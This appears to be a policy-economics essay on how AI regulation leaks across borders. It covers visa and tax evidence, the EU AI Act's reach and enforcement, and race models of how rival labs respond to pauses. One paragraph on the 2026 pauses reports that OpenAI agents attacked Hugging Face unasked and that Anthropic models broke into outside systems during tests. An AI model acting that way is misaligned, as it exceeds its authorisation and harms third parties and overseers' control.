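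The collapse of the dot-com boom could have affected the same companies at the same time, so Glennon also studied the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. In those years the government received so many applications in the first days that a computer picked the winners at random. Companies that were unlucky in the lotteries expanded abroad more, which supports her first result.

For every rejected visa, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired 0.9. A leakage rate would instead divide the hires abroad by the fall in employment at home. If a company loses 100 visas, hires 50 Americans instead and adds 40 people abroad, employment at home falls by 50 and the leakage rate is 0.8. If it hires no Americans, the rate is 0.4. The ratios also leave out any rejected applicants who find similar work with other employers in their own countries.

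Multinationals that already had large foreign operations responded most strongly to visa limits. Multinationals, which can move research abroad, do 80% of research and development in the United States, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). A start-up with one office would find it harder to do the same.

A visa limit makes it harder for a company to employ particular people but leaves the research legal. An AI rule could instead forbid some of the research without restricting whom the company hires. In either case the company could move the work to a foreign office, but the AI rule would also leave researchers at home with less to do, and some of them might then be willing to transfer abroad.

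### Taxes and the best inventors

In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015) studied inventors who moved between countries. They used patent records to follow inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000 and ranked them by how often later patents cited their work. The median inventor had 11 citations over a lifetime, while the average inventor in the top 1% had 1,019.

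These inventors earn enough to be affected by the top rate of income tax. Countries that raise it may also make other changes at the same time that drive inventors away, so Akcigit and colleagues compared the top 1% with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. Both groups faced the same economy and government, but fewer of the second group paid the top rate.

If a country raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%, inventors keep 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, or 10% less. The study's main estimates imply that the number of top 1% inventors working there would then fall by about 0.3% among natives and about 10% among foreigners. A country with 1,000 native and 200 foreign inventors of this standard would lose about 3 natives and 20 foreigners. Other versions of the estimate for foreigners give a loss of 6% instead of 10%.

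Akcigit and colleagues point out that foreigners respond more strongly partly because a tax change in one country can affect the choices of inventors from everywhere else. Inventors at multinationals were more likely to take advantage of tax differences, but inventors were less sensitive to the tax rate in a country where their employer did much of its research. A rule might therefore drive few people away from a company's main laboratory until the company began to move its research.

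When an inventor moves and keeps working, the headcount leakage rate is 1, because the country they leave loses one inventor and another country gains one. But few leave unless foreigners make up much of the workforce. Akcigit and colleagues cite research showing that immigrants account for roughly a quarter of American workers in innovation and entrepreneurship. If AI researchers had the same mix and responded like top inventors, a rule as unwelcome as a 10% cut in net pay would drive away just under 3% of them.

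### From inventors to AI researchers

These estimates are a rough guide to AI. The patent records end in 2000, before today's AI companies existed, and none of the studies measures how researchers respond to AI regulation. A rule may also affect researchers in ways that a tax doesn't. For example, higher pay may not make up for a cap that prevents them from working on the largest models. Some researchers may prefer to work in a country that takes safety seriously, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

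Counting departures after a new AI rule wouldn't show whether the rule caused them, because researchers also move for pay, visas and access to computing power. A cap on training could itself reduce access to computing power, so part of its effect would look like a separate cause. A better test, like the study of inventors, would compare researchers whose work the rule restricts with others in the same country whose work it doesn't. If people training the largest models left much more often than people with similar pay and visas who worked on small models, the rule would probably be responsible.

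The evidence supports treating the movement of people separately from the movement of work in a two-region model. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers in country A, a quarter of them foreign, and laboratories abroad. A rule in country A ends 200 of those jobs. If the company hires 0.4 people abroad for each lost job, as the average multinational did for each rejected visa, its foreign laboratories gain 80 researchers. If researchers also dislike the rule as much as a 10% cut in net pay, about 27 of the 1,000 eventually move away. The hiring could begin within a year, while the departures would probably take longer.

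A one-economy model would not count either group as a loss. A model with two regions would show 80 new researchers in F but could still exaggerate how much F gains, because they work for a company from R and most of what they learn goes back to its headquarters unless they publish or change jobs. The leakage rate could therefore be 0.4 for the place where the research is done and close to 0 for the country whose companies own the results. If R's government wants to slow its own companies, it has to decide whether the rule also covers their foreign laboratories.

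## The EU AI Act and the reach of a regional rule

A government can also regulate the products companies sell in its market, wherever their researchers work. The European Union did this in the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for other risky uses, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. An American company that sells such a model in the EU has the same duties as a French one.

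### Sale and use instead of development

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU. For example, a Brazilian company that runs software to rank job applicants for a German employer has to comply, even if the software runs only in Brazil.

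Organisations in the EU that use AI in their work have to comply with the Act because of their location. But if a German bank moved its credit-scoring department to Singapore and kept lending in Germany, the Act would still apply because the AI's output would be used in the EU.

The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts AI made only for scientific research or used only for military purposes. As Article 2 is written, a company could train a model in Paris and sell it only in the United States without taking on any of the Act's duties for model providers.

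Relocation should therefore cause little leakage. As with the GDPR, the AI Act applies to a developer with European customers wherever it is based. The developer can escape the Act only by giving up those customers, which it can do without moving.

The research exemption also limits how much the Act can slow AI progress. In the AI Futures Model, progress speeds up when a developer uses AI in its own lab to write code and choose experiments. A developer could do that in California with a model it never releases in Europe. It is less clear whether code the model wrote for a product sold in Europe would count as output used there.

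### The Act in late 2026

The Act's duties apply in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Powers to enforce those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
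| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

According to the National Law Review, the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment were due in August 2026, but an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to missing technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another postponement if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market when the duties start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch early, so the rule might speed up some European launches for a year or two.

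The delay doesn't affect general-purpose models. Their developers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission reports that most of these developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order changes. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU, but it prefers to start with technical discussions.

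Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including where these affected the EU. Both companies are American, so the Act is already being applied to companies outside Europe. Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. His newsletter also covers an open letter asking EU leaders to make sure that evaluations, fines and removals follow the Commission's requests, which suggests that none had followed by then.

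Staffing may limit enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

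### Why a regional rule might spread

Companies sometimes follow one region's strict rules everywhere they operate. Anu Bradford, a law professor, called this the Brussels effect when the region is the EU. An older name, the California effect, comes from that state's car emission limits, which were stricter than those in the rest of the United States. The effect is de facto when companies change their products worldwide though no law outside the region requires it, and de jure when other governments copy the rule, as twelve eastern states sought to do with California's car standards in 1994.

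Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* summarises Bradford's five conditions for the de facto effect. The region needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. Companies must be unable to avoid the rules by moving the regulated activity, and separate versions must cost more than a single compliant one. Rules on hazardous waste fail the fourth condition because companies can ship the waste abroad. The AI Act does well on that condition because it applies according to where the customer is.

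Keeping a separate version for one region costs more when a developer has to split the versions early in development. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected companies to apply EU rules outside the EU (a de facto effect) where compliance requires such early changes, because they would otherwise have to maintain two sets of technology. The December 2026 ban on sexual imagery covers general image tools without adequate safeguards, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists examples of suitable safeguards. A developer could filter a model's output for European users only, but removing such images from the training data would change the model for every user.

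Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect was particularly likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring and government uses, whose markets are more regional. Most of these predictions concern high-risk systems, which made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The 2026 delay means nobody can test those predictions until at least December 2027. The report also predates ChatGPT and the Act's duties for general-purpose models, though Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated that legislators might add such duties.

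Josephson estimated the chance of a de facto effect for three kinds of Californian rule. He put it at about 80% for risk-based rules like the EU's. He gave the same estimate for safety requirements on models trained on Californians' personal data, because developers can't easily identify and remove that data. He estimated only about 20% for requirements triggered by the amount of computation used in training, because public support was weak and developers could avoid the rule. A developer could save a copy of the model before training reached the threshold, sell that copy in California and continue training the version for everyone else.

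These probabilities are one author's judgement, and the first two rely heavily on earlier privacy rules and on Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis. But if Josephson is right about computation, the rule that is easiest to enter in a takeoff model is also the least likely to spread.

### How a developer might choose

To illustrate these conditions, suppose a developer has annual sales of $10 billion, $2 billion of them in Europe, where it earns a profit of $800 million. Complying with a rule costs a fixed percentage of the sales of any compliant version. Maintaining a separate European version costs another $300 million a year.

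| Cost of the rule, as a share of sales | Comply everywhere | Sell a separate European version | Leave Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | $340 million | $800 million |
| 10% | $1,000 million | $500 million | $800 million |
| 30% | $3,000 million | $900 million | $800 million |

The developer applies the rule everywhere if complying costs less than 3.75% of sales, makes a separate version for Europe if it costs between 3.75% and 25%, and leaves Europe if it costs more than 25%. Cheaper rules therefore spread more easily, but they also slow AI development less.

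A fourth option is to break the rule. The maximum fine of 3% would be $300 million for this developer, and losing the European market for a year would cost another $800 million. With a 2% rule, breaking it saves $200 million, so the developer has a financial reason to comply only if it thinks the chance of incurring both penalties is above about 18%. A small enforcement team could lead the developer to think the chance is lower.

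### Evasion, withdrawal and lenient regimes

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. Within one jurisdiction, the game has four possible outcomes. The government may leave AI unregulated, companies may adapt to its rules, some may evade the rules while others comply, or some may leave the market. Between jurisdictions, many local regimes can coexist, governments can harmonise their rules, one region can impose its rules on the rest, or the world can split into separate markets.

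*AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) argues that a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term because governments connect AI with national security and economic independence. It cites a January 2025 executive order by President Trump that removed several safety requirements as an invitation to companies to move. Moving an activity to a place with more lenient rules is known as regulatory arbitrage. Governments that try to prevent it by extending their rules abroad may push companies out of their markets instead, which the paper describes as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation.

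Companies can also exploit differences between jurisdictions to get weaker rules. Lancieri and colleagues argue that this can lead regulators to serve companies' interests, and that the French developer Mistral has partly achieved this in the EU. If a government weakens a rule to keep companies from leaving and none leave, measured leakage is zero even though the rule has lost some of its effect.

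Other countries haven't simply copied the AI Act. Fritz and Giardini compared 11 AI rulebooks that pursue the same international principles and found that their priorities and specific requirements differed. The EU devotes over 40% of its requirements to accountability and 15% to fairness, while China devotes over 30% to fairness. They warn that companies may leave some markets because complying with many different rulebooks costs too much, and that small companies suffer most.

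*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a report by the industry group ITIF, says that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, or a year's work for 355 people, on complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for large online platforms, so the figure doesn't measure the work of complying with the AI Act. ITIF argues for American technology leadership and regards European fines on American companies as weakening it. China has compulsory security assessments, which ITIF overlooks when it claims that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home. Chinese developers that sell in Europe also have to obey the AI Act.

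The KI Bundesverband, a German association of AI companies, surveyed 113 AI start-ups in the EU before the Act became law. They expected 33–50% of their systems to count as high-risk, far more than the Commission had assumed for the whole market. In the same survey, 73% of venture capital investors expected the Act to make European start-ups less competitive. These are predictions by people with an interest in lighter rules, and the start-ups surveyed may not be representative of the whole market.

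A February 2026 survey by The App Association, a trade group for app developers, asked about experience instead of expectations. According to TechRound's *Experts Comment*, 58% of developers in the EU and the United Kingdom reported that regulation had delayed a launch. The average loss was between €94,000 and €322,000 a year. The group campaigns against rules that it believes slow access to the most capable models. The survey covers more than the AI Act because it includes British developers, who have to follow the Act only for what they sell or others use in the EU. It also took place before the Commission could enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers.

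### Products that companies withheld

The best-documented withdrawals from Europe involve large American companies, but mostly other laws:

| Company | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Delayed the launch of its AI tools in the EU in 2024 | Regulatory concerns |
| Apple | Held back its AI features from Europe in 2024 | Competition rules |
| Microsoft | Delayed its AI assistant in Europe | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act |

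Fritz and Giardini describe the first two cases and ITIF the third. Meta and Apple both released versions of their assistants in the EU in spring 2025, so these delays lasted months. Companies may also blame regulation for a delay that has other causes, such as unfinished translations.

The Commission applies several laws to AI at once, which makes it hard to isolate the AI Act's effect. For example, in January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X over its Grok chatbot under the Digital Services Act, a law on online content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

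Some companies have stayed out of China for longer. Google and Meta left rather than comply with its censorship laws, and OpenAI withdrew in 2024. In each case, the developers kept building their models. Withholding a product changes who can use it, but it affects development only if the lost sales reduce the money available for research and chips.

### Measured effects on AI activity

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares patent applications in Europe and elsewhere around three EU laws. Core AI patent applications from the EU were 97.9% higher in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, than their 2016–2020 average. The increase was 78.6% in the United States and 102.3% in the rest of the world. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that the Act did not suppress innovation.

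That is more than the evidence can support. The study has only one year of data after the proposal, when the law was still three years from adoption, and patents from 2021 mostly reflect research that began earlier. The study also compared Europe with a weighted mix of the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Switzerland that had followed a similar path. Europe did 3.8 percentage points better than the mix, but the test put the probability of seeing such a result by chance at 0.58.

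Tomić and Dragičević's finding on talent is also ambiguous. In 2022, European applicants filed about 98 AI patents based on work by inventors in the United States, while American applicants filed about 77 based on work by inventors in Europe. They interpret this as a flow of talent to Europe, but European companies with laboratories in the United States would produce the same pattern, and the research would then be happening there.

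By one estimate, regulation explains about 2% of the gap between European and American R&D spending relative to GDP. The estimate uses an index of general product-market regulation, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI rules. EU R&D spending rose from 2.13% of GDP in 2018–2020 to 2.22% in 2021–2023, while American spending rose from 3.21% to 3.55%. These figures cover all industries and end before the AI Act became law, so they can't be used to calculate a leakage rate for AI investment. The effect of enforcement that began in August 2026 will take years to appear in such data.

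### The outcomes in a two-region model

The earlier two-region arithmetic used R's share of the world's AI input. For a rule on sales, the relevant share is the one held by the developers that follow the rule, wherever they are. Suppose that the EU hosts 5% of the world's AI input. Foreign developers that sell in the EU hold another 75% and make 20% of their sales there, and developers that don't sell in the EU hold the remaining 20%. Suppose also that a strict rule reduces a developer's input by 10% if the developer applies it to its whole business. European developers do so because they sell mostly at home.

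The table shows changes as percentages of world input. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What foreign developers do | Change in the EU | Change elsewhere | Change in the world | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule everywhere | −0.5 | −7.5 | −8.0 | −15 |
| Make a European version, which costs 1% of their input | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −1.5 |
| Leave Europe and cut their input by 2% | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3 |
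| Ignore the rule | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ignore the rule and attract a tenth of the EU's input | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For a region of this size, a one-economy model implies a leakage rate of −19, meaning that the rest of the world cuts 19 units of input for every unit the region cuts. That is absurd for a cap on training in Europe, but a full Brussels effect, in which developers apply the EU's rules worldwide, would come close to it. Even an 8% cut in world input would set AI back by less than three weeks if input grows fivefold a year. The Act's present duties for model developers are mostly documentation, testing and reducing risks, so they probably take up much less than a tenth of a developer's input.

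The cut in input assumed for developers that leave Europe is a guess. They lose a fifth of their sales, but investors pay for much of their spending, and chips that served European customers can serve others. European developers might also win the customers left behind. If this raised input in the EU above its level without the rule, there would be no loss at home, so the leakage rate would be meaningless.

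The de jure effect requires a different change to the model. If another government copies the rule, its territory becomes part of R. If a country with 15% of world input copied the EU's rule, R's share would rise from 5% to 20%, and a rule on domestic development would affect four times as much input. A copied law may be weaker than the original, so the modeller would need a separate value for how much it cuts input in each country.

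The model also needs a separate level of automation for each region, because withholding an AI assistant from Europe delays the automation of office work only there.

A rule on sales delays when a new level of capability is first reached only if developers change how they train the model or use it internally. Suppose a developer finishes its model in month 18 and then spends three months testing it for release in Europe. European customers get the model in month 21, but the developer's own researchers can start using it in month 18.

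## The 2026 pauses and the response of rivals

No country has yet set a legal limit on the speed of frontier AI development, so there is no direct evidence of how foreign developers would respond to one. The closest cases come from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work while competitors could continue theirs.

A company's pause is only a proxy for a national rule. A company chooses what to stop and can start again whenever it likes, whereas a law would apply to every developer in the country until the government changed it. A law might also lead foreign governments to subsidise their own developers, which a delay of a few weeks at one company is unlikely to do.

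### Who slowed down

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before it develops or releases more capable models. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors were doing. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

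OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in the summer of 2026 after security failures. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Because both companies were responding to specific incidents, these pauses are weak evidence about a slowdown meant to last a year or more.

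In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a wider slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on limits to the pace of progress, and he wanted the United States to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. The only step Anthropic took alone was to promise independent evaluators the same access as employees, which doesn't in itself slow its research.

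Amodei's essay linked to an open letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026).

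The American government refused to slow down. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. But in September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking about AI. On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI.

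In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and compliance. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

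In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed that Congress turn such measures into law, including a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and he wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90. If a company finished a new frontier model every six months, its researchers would have to rely on the previous one for a third to half of the time. The wait would weaken the loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but only for developers under American law. The European Union's rules on model sales, by contrast, apply to any company with European customers.

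Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. These limits would restrict how far AI develops, but not necessarily how fast. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases can't have been a response to it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes a reaction that treated the releases as evidence that Google wasn't slowing down. Any response would appear in the training runs that rivals start in 2027, and outsiders would have to guess what those rivals had planned before the announcement.

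### The argument that slowing alone hands over the lead

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Companies also fear losing customers to one another. A leading company that slows down loses sales, influence and perhaps its ability to set an example on safety, while the public still faces the risks of the AI its rivals build.

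*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper objects that the two choices aren't independent, because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If a government can influence its rival's choice, it will get the wrong answer by comparing its options as if the rival's behaviour were fixed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related mistake, in which each side undervalues waiting because it sees arriving second as a threat to its existence.

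China's behaviour is a better test than its rhetoric. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that China is not racing without restraint. By the end of 2025, more than 700 generative AI models had completed the filing that China requires before public release. To build demand for domestic chips, Beijing also discouraged its developers from buying Nvidia's H200, which is better than the Chinese alternatives. Both facts show that China will accept some harm to its AI industry. They are weaker evidence that it would slow down if the United States did. The filing rule covers public services, not training, and a government could reject foreign chips because it expects a long race and doesn't want to depend on its rival's suppliers.

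An American order on 12 June 2026 came closer to a national rule that binds only the leader. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised it as available across borders. The American government later reversed its ban on Fable 5.

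The order didn't improve Z.ai's model, because frontier models take a long time to train. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the model's release as a reaction to the order, which may be true of the marketing. The order's main effect was probably on customers. Chinese models that users can download had already grown from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth came before the order, and OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from a developer. Even so, a government that makes access unreliable gives foreign customers a reason to switch, and their payments can then fund a rival's research.

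### The argument that a leader pulls the field along

The opposing argument is that a slower leader makes everyone slower. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Competitors learn from a leader's results which methods work, and investors become more willing to fund them. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes others to race, and that a company can set an example on safety from second place.

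Followers can also learn directly from a leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce such outputs independently. Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation and controls on exports of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan would slow the leader while restricting the follower's inputs, so it doesn't rely on Chinese developers slowing down voluntarily.

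If a rule makes research more expensive in one large country, developers there do less of it, and world research falls unless the leakage rate is 1 or more. This is another reasonable argument for expecting a lower world total but, as in the race between two regions, a close rival could still reach a dangerous capability sooner.

A leader's pause also takes time to slow followers that depend on its work. Suppose that a leader pauses for 12 months, a follower is nine months behind, and a third of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work. The follower can keep learning from what the leader has already released, so it may not lose that third until it catches up in month 9. It would then end the pause two months ahead, compared with three if it had never needed the leader. If it lost the third immediately, it would make only eight months of progress and end the pause one month behind.

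What the leader pauses therefore matters as much as how long the pause lasts. Followers can keep learning from a developer that stops training but still sells its best model. If the developer instead keeps training but withholds its models, as Musk suggested, followers get no new examples to learn from while its private lead grows. Anthropic did some of both in November. It delayed a large training run and held back new frontier models but continued its smaller research projects.

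### How far behind the followers are

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice, so he had reason to emphasise how small the leads are. His estimate is still close to the six-to-seven-month gap that Epoch AI found between open-weight and closed models on cyber tests.

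A company that pauses alone has a few months before an American competitor passes it. If American law stopped all American developers, the nearest rivals not bound by it would be Chinese developers, who are six to 12 months behind. A national rule could therefore hold back the frontier for longer than a single company could, but not beyond the country's lead unless foreign developers slowed down too.

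The American lead over China may also be shrinking. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between the two countries' systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and argues from this that deregulation can't produce a lasting advantage. If rivals catch up within months anyway, a country gains little by giving up safety rules for speed. But a small lead also weakens the case for a long pause by one country, because the pause would soon use it up. Gaps in test scores don't translate directly into months, though, since a 2% gap may take a long time to close on a test where few systems can improve.

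Computing power gives a rough check on how much followers learn from leaders. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If the leader stands still, a follower would close a sevenfold gap in about 20 months at 3.3-fold annual growth, the rate for the world's total stock, or in about 15 months at fivefold growth, the rate for the largest training runs. Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months is shorter than either, so Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than one would expect from their chips alone.

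Learning from American work would explain the difference, but Chinese developers may also be concentrating their chips on fewer projects, renting foreign data centres or writing more efficient algorithms. Their models may also do better on public tests than in practical use. Only the first explanation implies that they would slow down if the Americans did, so a small lag does not settle whether they depend on American work. A better test would be whether the gap narrows more slowly after the leader stops releasing models. Anthropic's decision to hold back new releases is too recent and too limited to provide that test.

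### When a rival speeds up, holds its pace or slows down

Economists have tried to work out rivals' responses from their incentives. In an early model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) showed that the value of building advanced AI first can lead developers to neglect safety. Each developer in the model decides only once, so it can't be used to study how one developer reacts as another slows down over time.

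*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect a loss from it, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would harm them whether or not they took part.

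If one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Credibility matters here because Anthropic weakened its commitment in February and can end the November delay whenever it chooses. A law is harder to reverse, so in this model rivals should respond more strongly to a national rule than to a company's promise. The model also helps explain why companies ask for rules they could follow voluntarily, since common limits relieve the pressure to keep up. Critics offer a less flattering explanation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow.

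Gan's model is the closest to the takeoff models. It follows AI from the automation of machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Unlike the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, it has several competing labs, each of which chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs, but arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

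In the baseline, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The rule would leave 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which is close to a ban. These numbers illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, the model could not explain why labs race as fast as Gan assumes.

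In Gan's formula for the prize, each month that a lab delays alone lowers its odds against a rival by about 7%. If three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A lab that arrives six weeks late has a 31% chance, and one that arrives a year late has 17%. The 7% follows from a sensitivity to delay that Gan chose so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research, not from market data.

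How rivals respond depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. After one lab makes a small cut in its research, the others slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the left side is smaller. Here Π is the prize, B is what each lab is worth even if it doesn't win, and N is the number of labs. Two forces pull in opposite directions. With one competitor falling behind, an extra month of speed usually wins more of the prize for those that remain. But they also have more to lose in a catastrophe, because they are now more likely to win. The second force dominates when the prize is large.

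The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. A lone rival therefore always slows down, while several rivals may speed up. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times B, so a small cut by one lab leaves the others' speed unchanged. With four labs and the same prize, the other labs would have a reason to speed up, but in this calibration they are already at the model's maximum speed.

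Even a large cut by one lab has a limited effect on its rivals' willingness to delay. In the baseline, the three racing labs accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk over the takeoff, by at least 0.083. Gan's equations imply that if one lab dropped out, this threshold would fall to 0.075 for the other two. Under a common rule, it would be 0.0025.

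The model has no foreign labs, so its common rule resembles a worldwide cap more than an American law. If three American labs followed the rule while a Chinese lab nine months behind kept racing, the first arrival would be the Chinese lab's, after about 27 months instead of 69. The rule would then delay the first arrival by nine months instead of 51.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm moves ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader may pause until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower races to close the gap. Once the firms are level, they can advance together at the speed of safety research.

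A leader's restraint can still succeed when a follower races to catch up, because the frontier doesn't move until the follower reaches it. Success depends on whether the follower then slows down. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

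| Model | Condition | How rivals respond when one developer slows |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The commitment is credible | They slow down |
| Gan | Large prize or only two labs | They slow down, but only part of the way |
| Gan | Small prize and three or more labs | They speed up if they can |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Low risk of disaster | They keep racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | High risk of disaster | A follower races until it is level, then both slow down |

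Restraint is harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This complicates a strategy of withholding models to slow followers, since the secrecy would also make rivals suspect that the leader hadn't slowed down. Embedded evaluators could reassure rivals, but only if the rivals trusted them and learned what they found. The hotline between the United States and China is for reporting incidents, so neither government would learn from it how fast the other's developers are moving.
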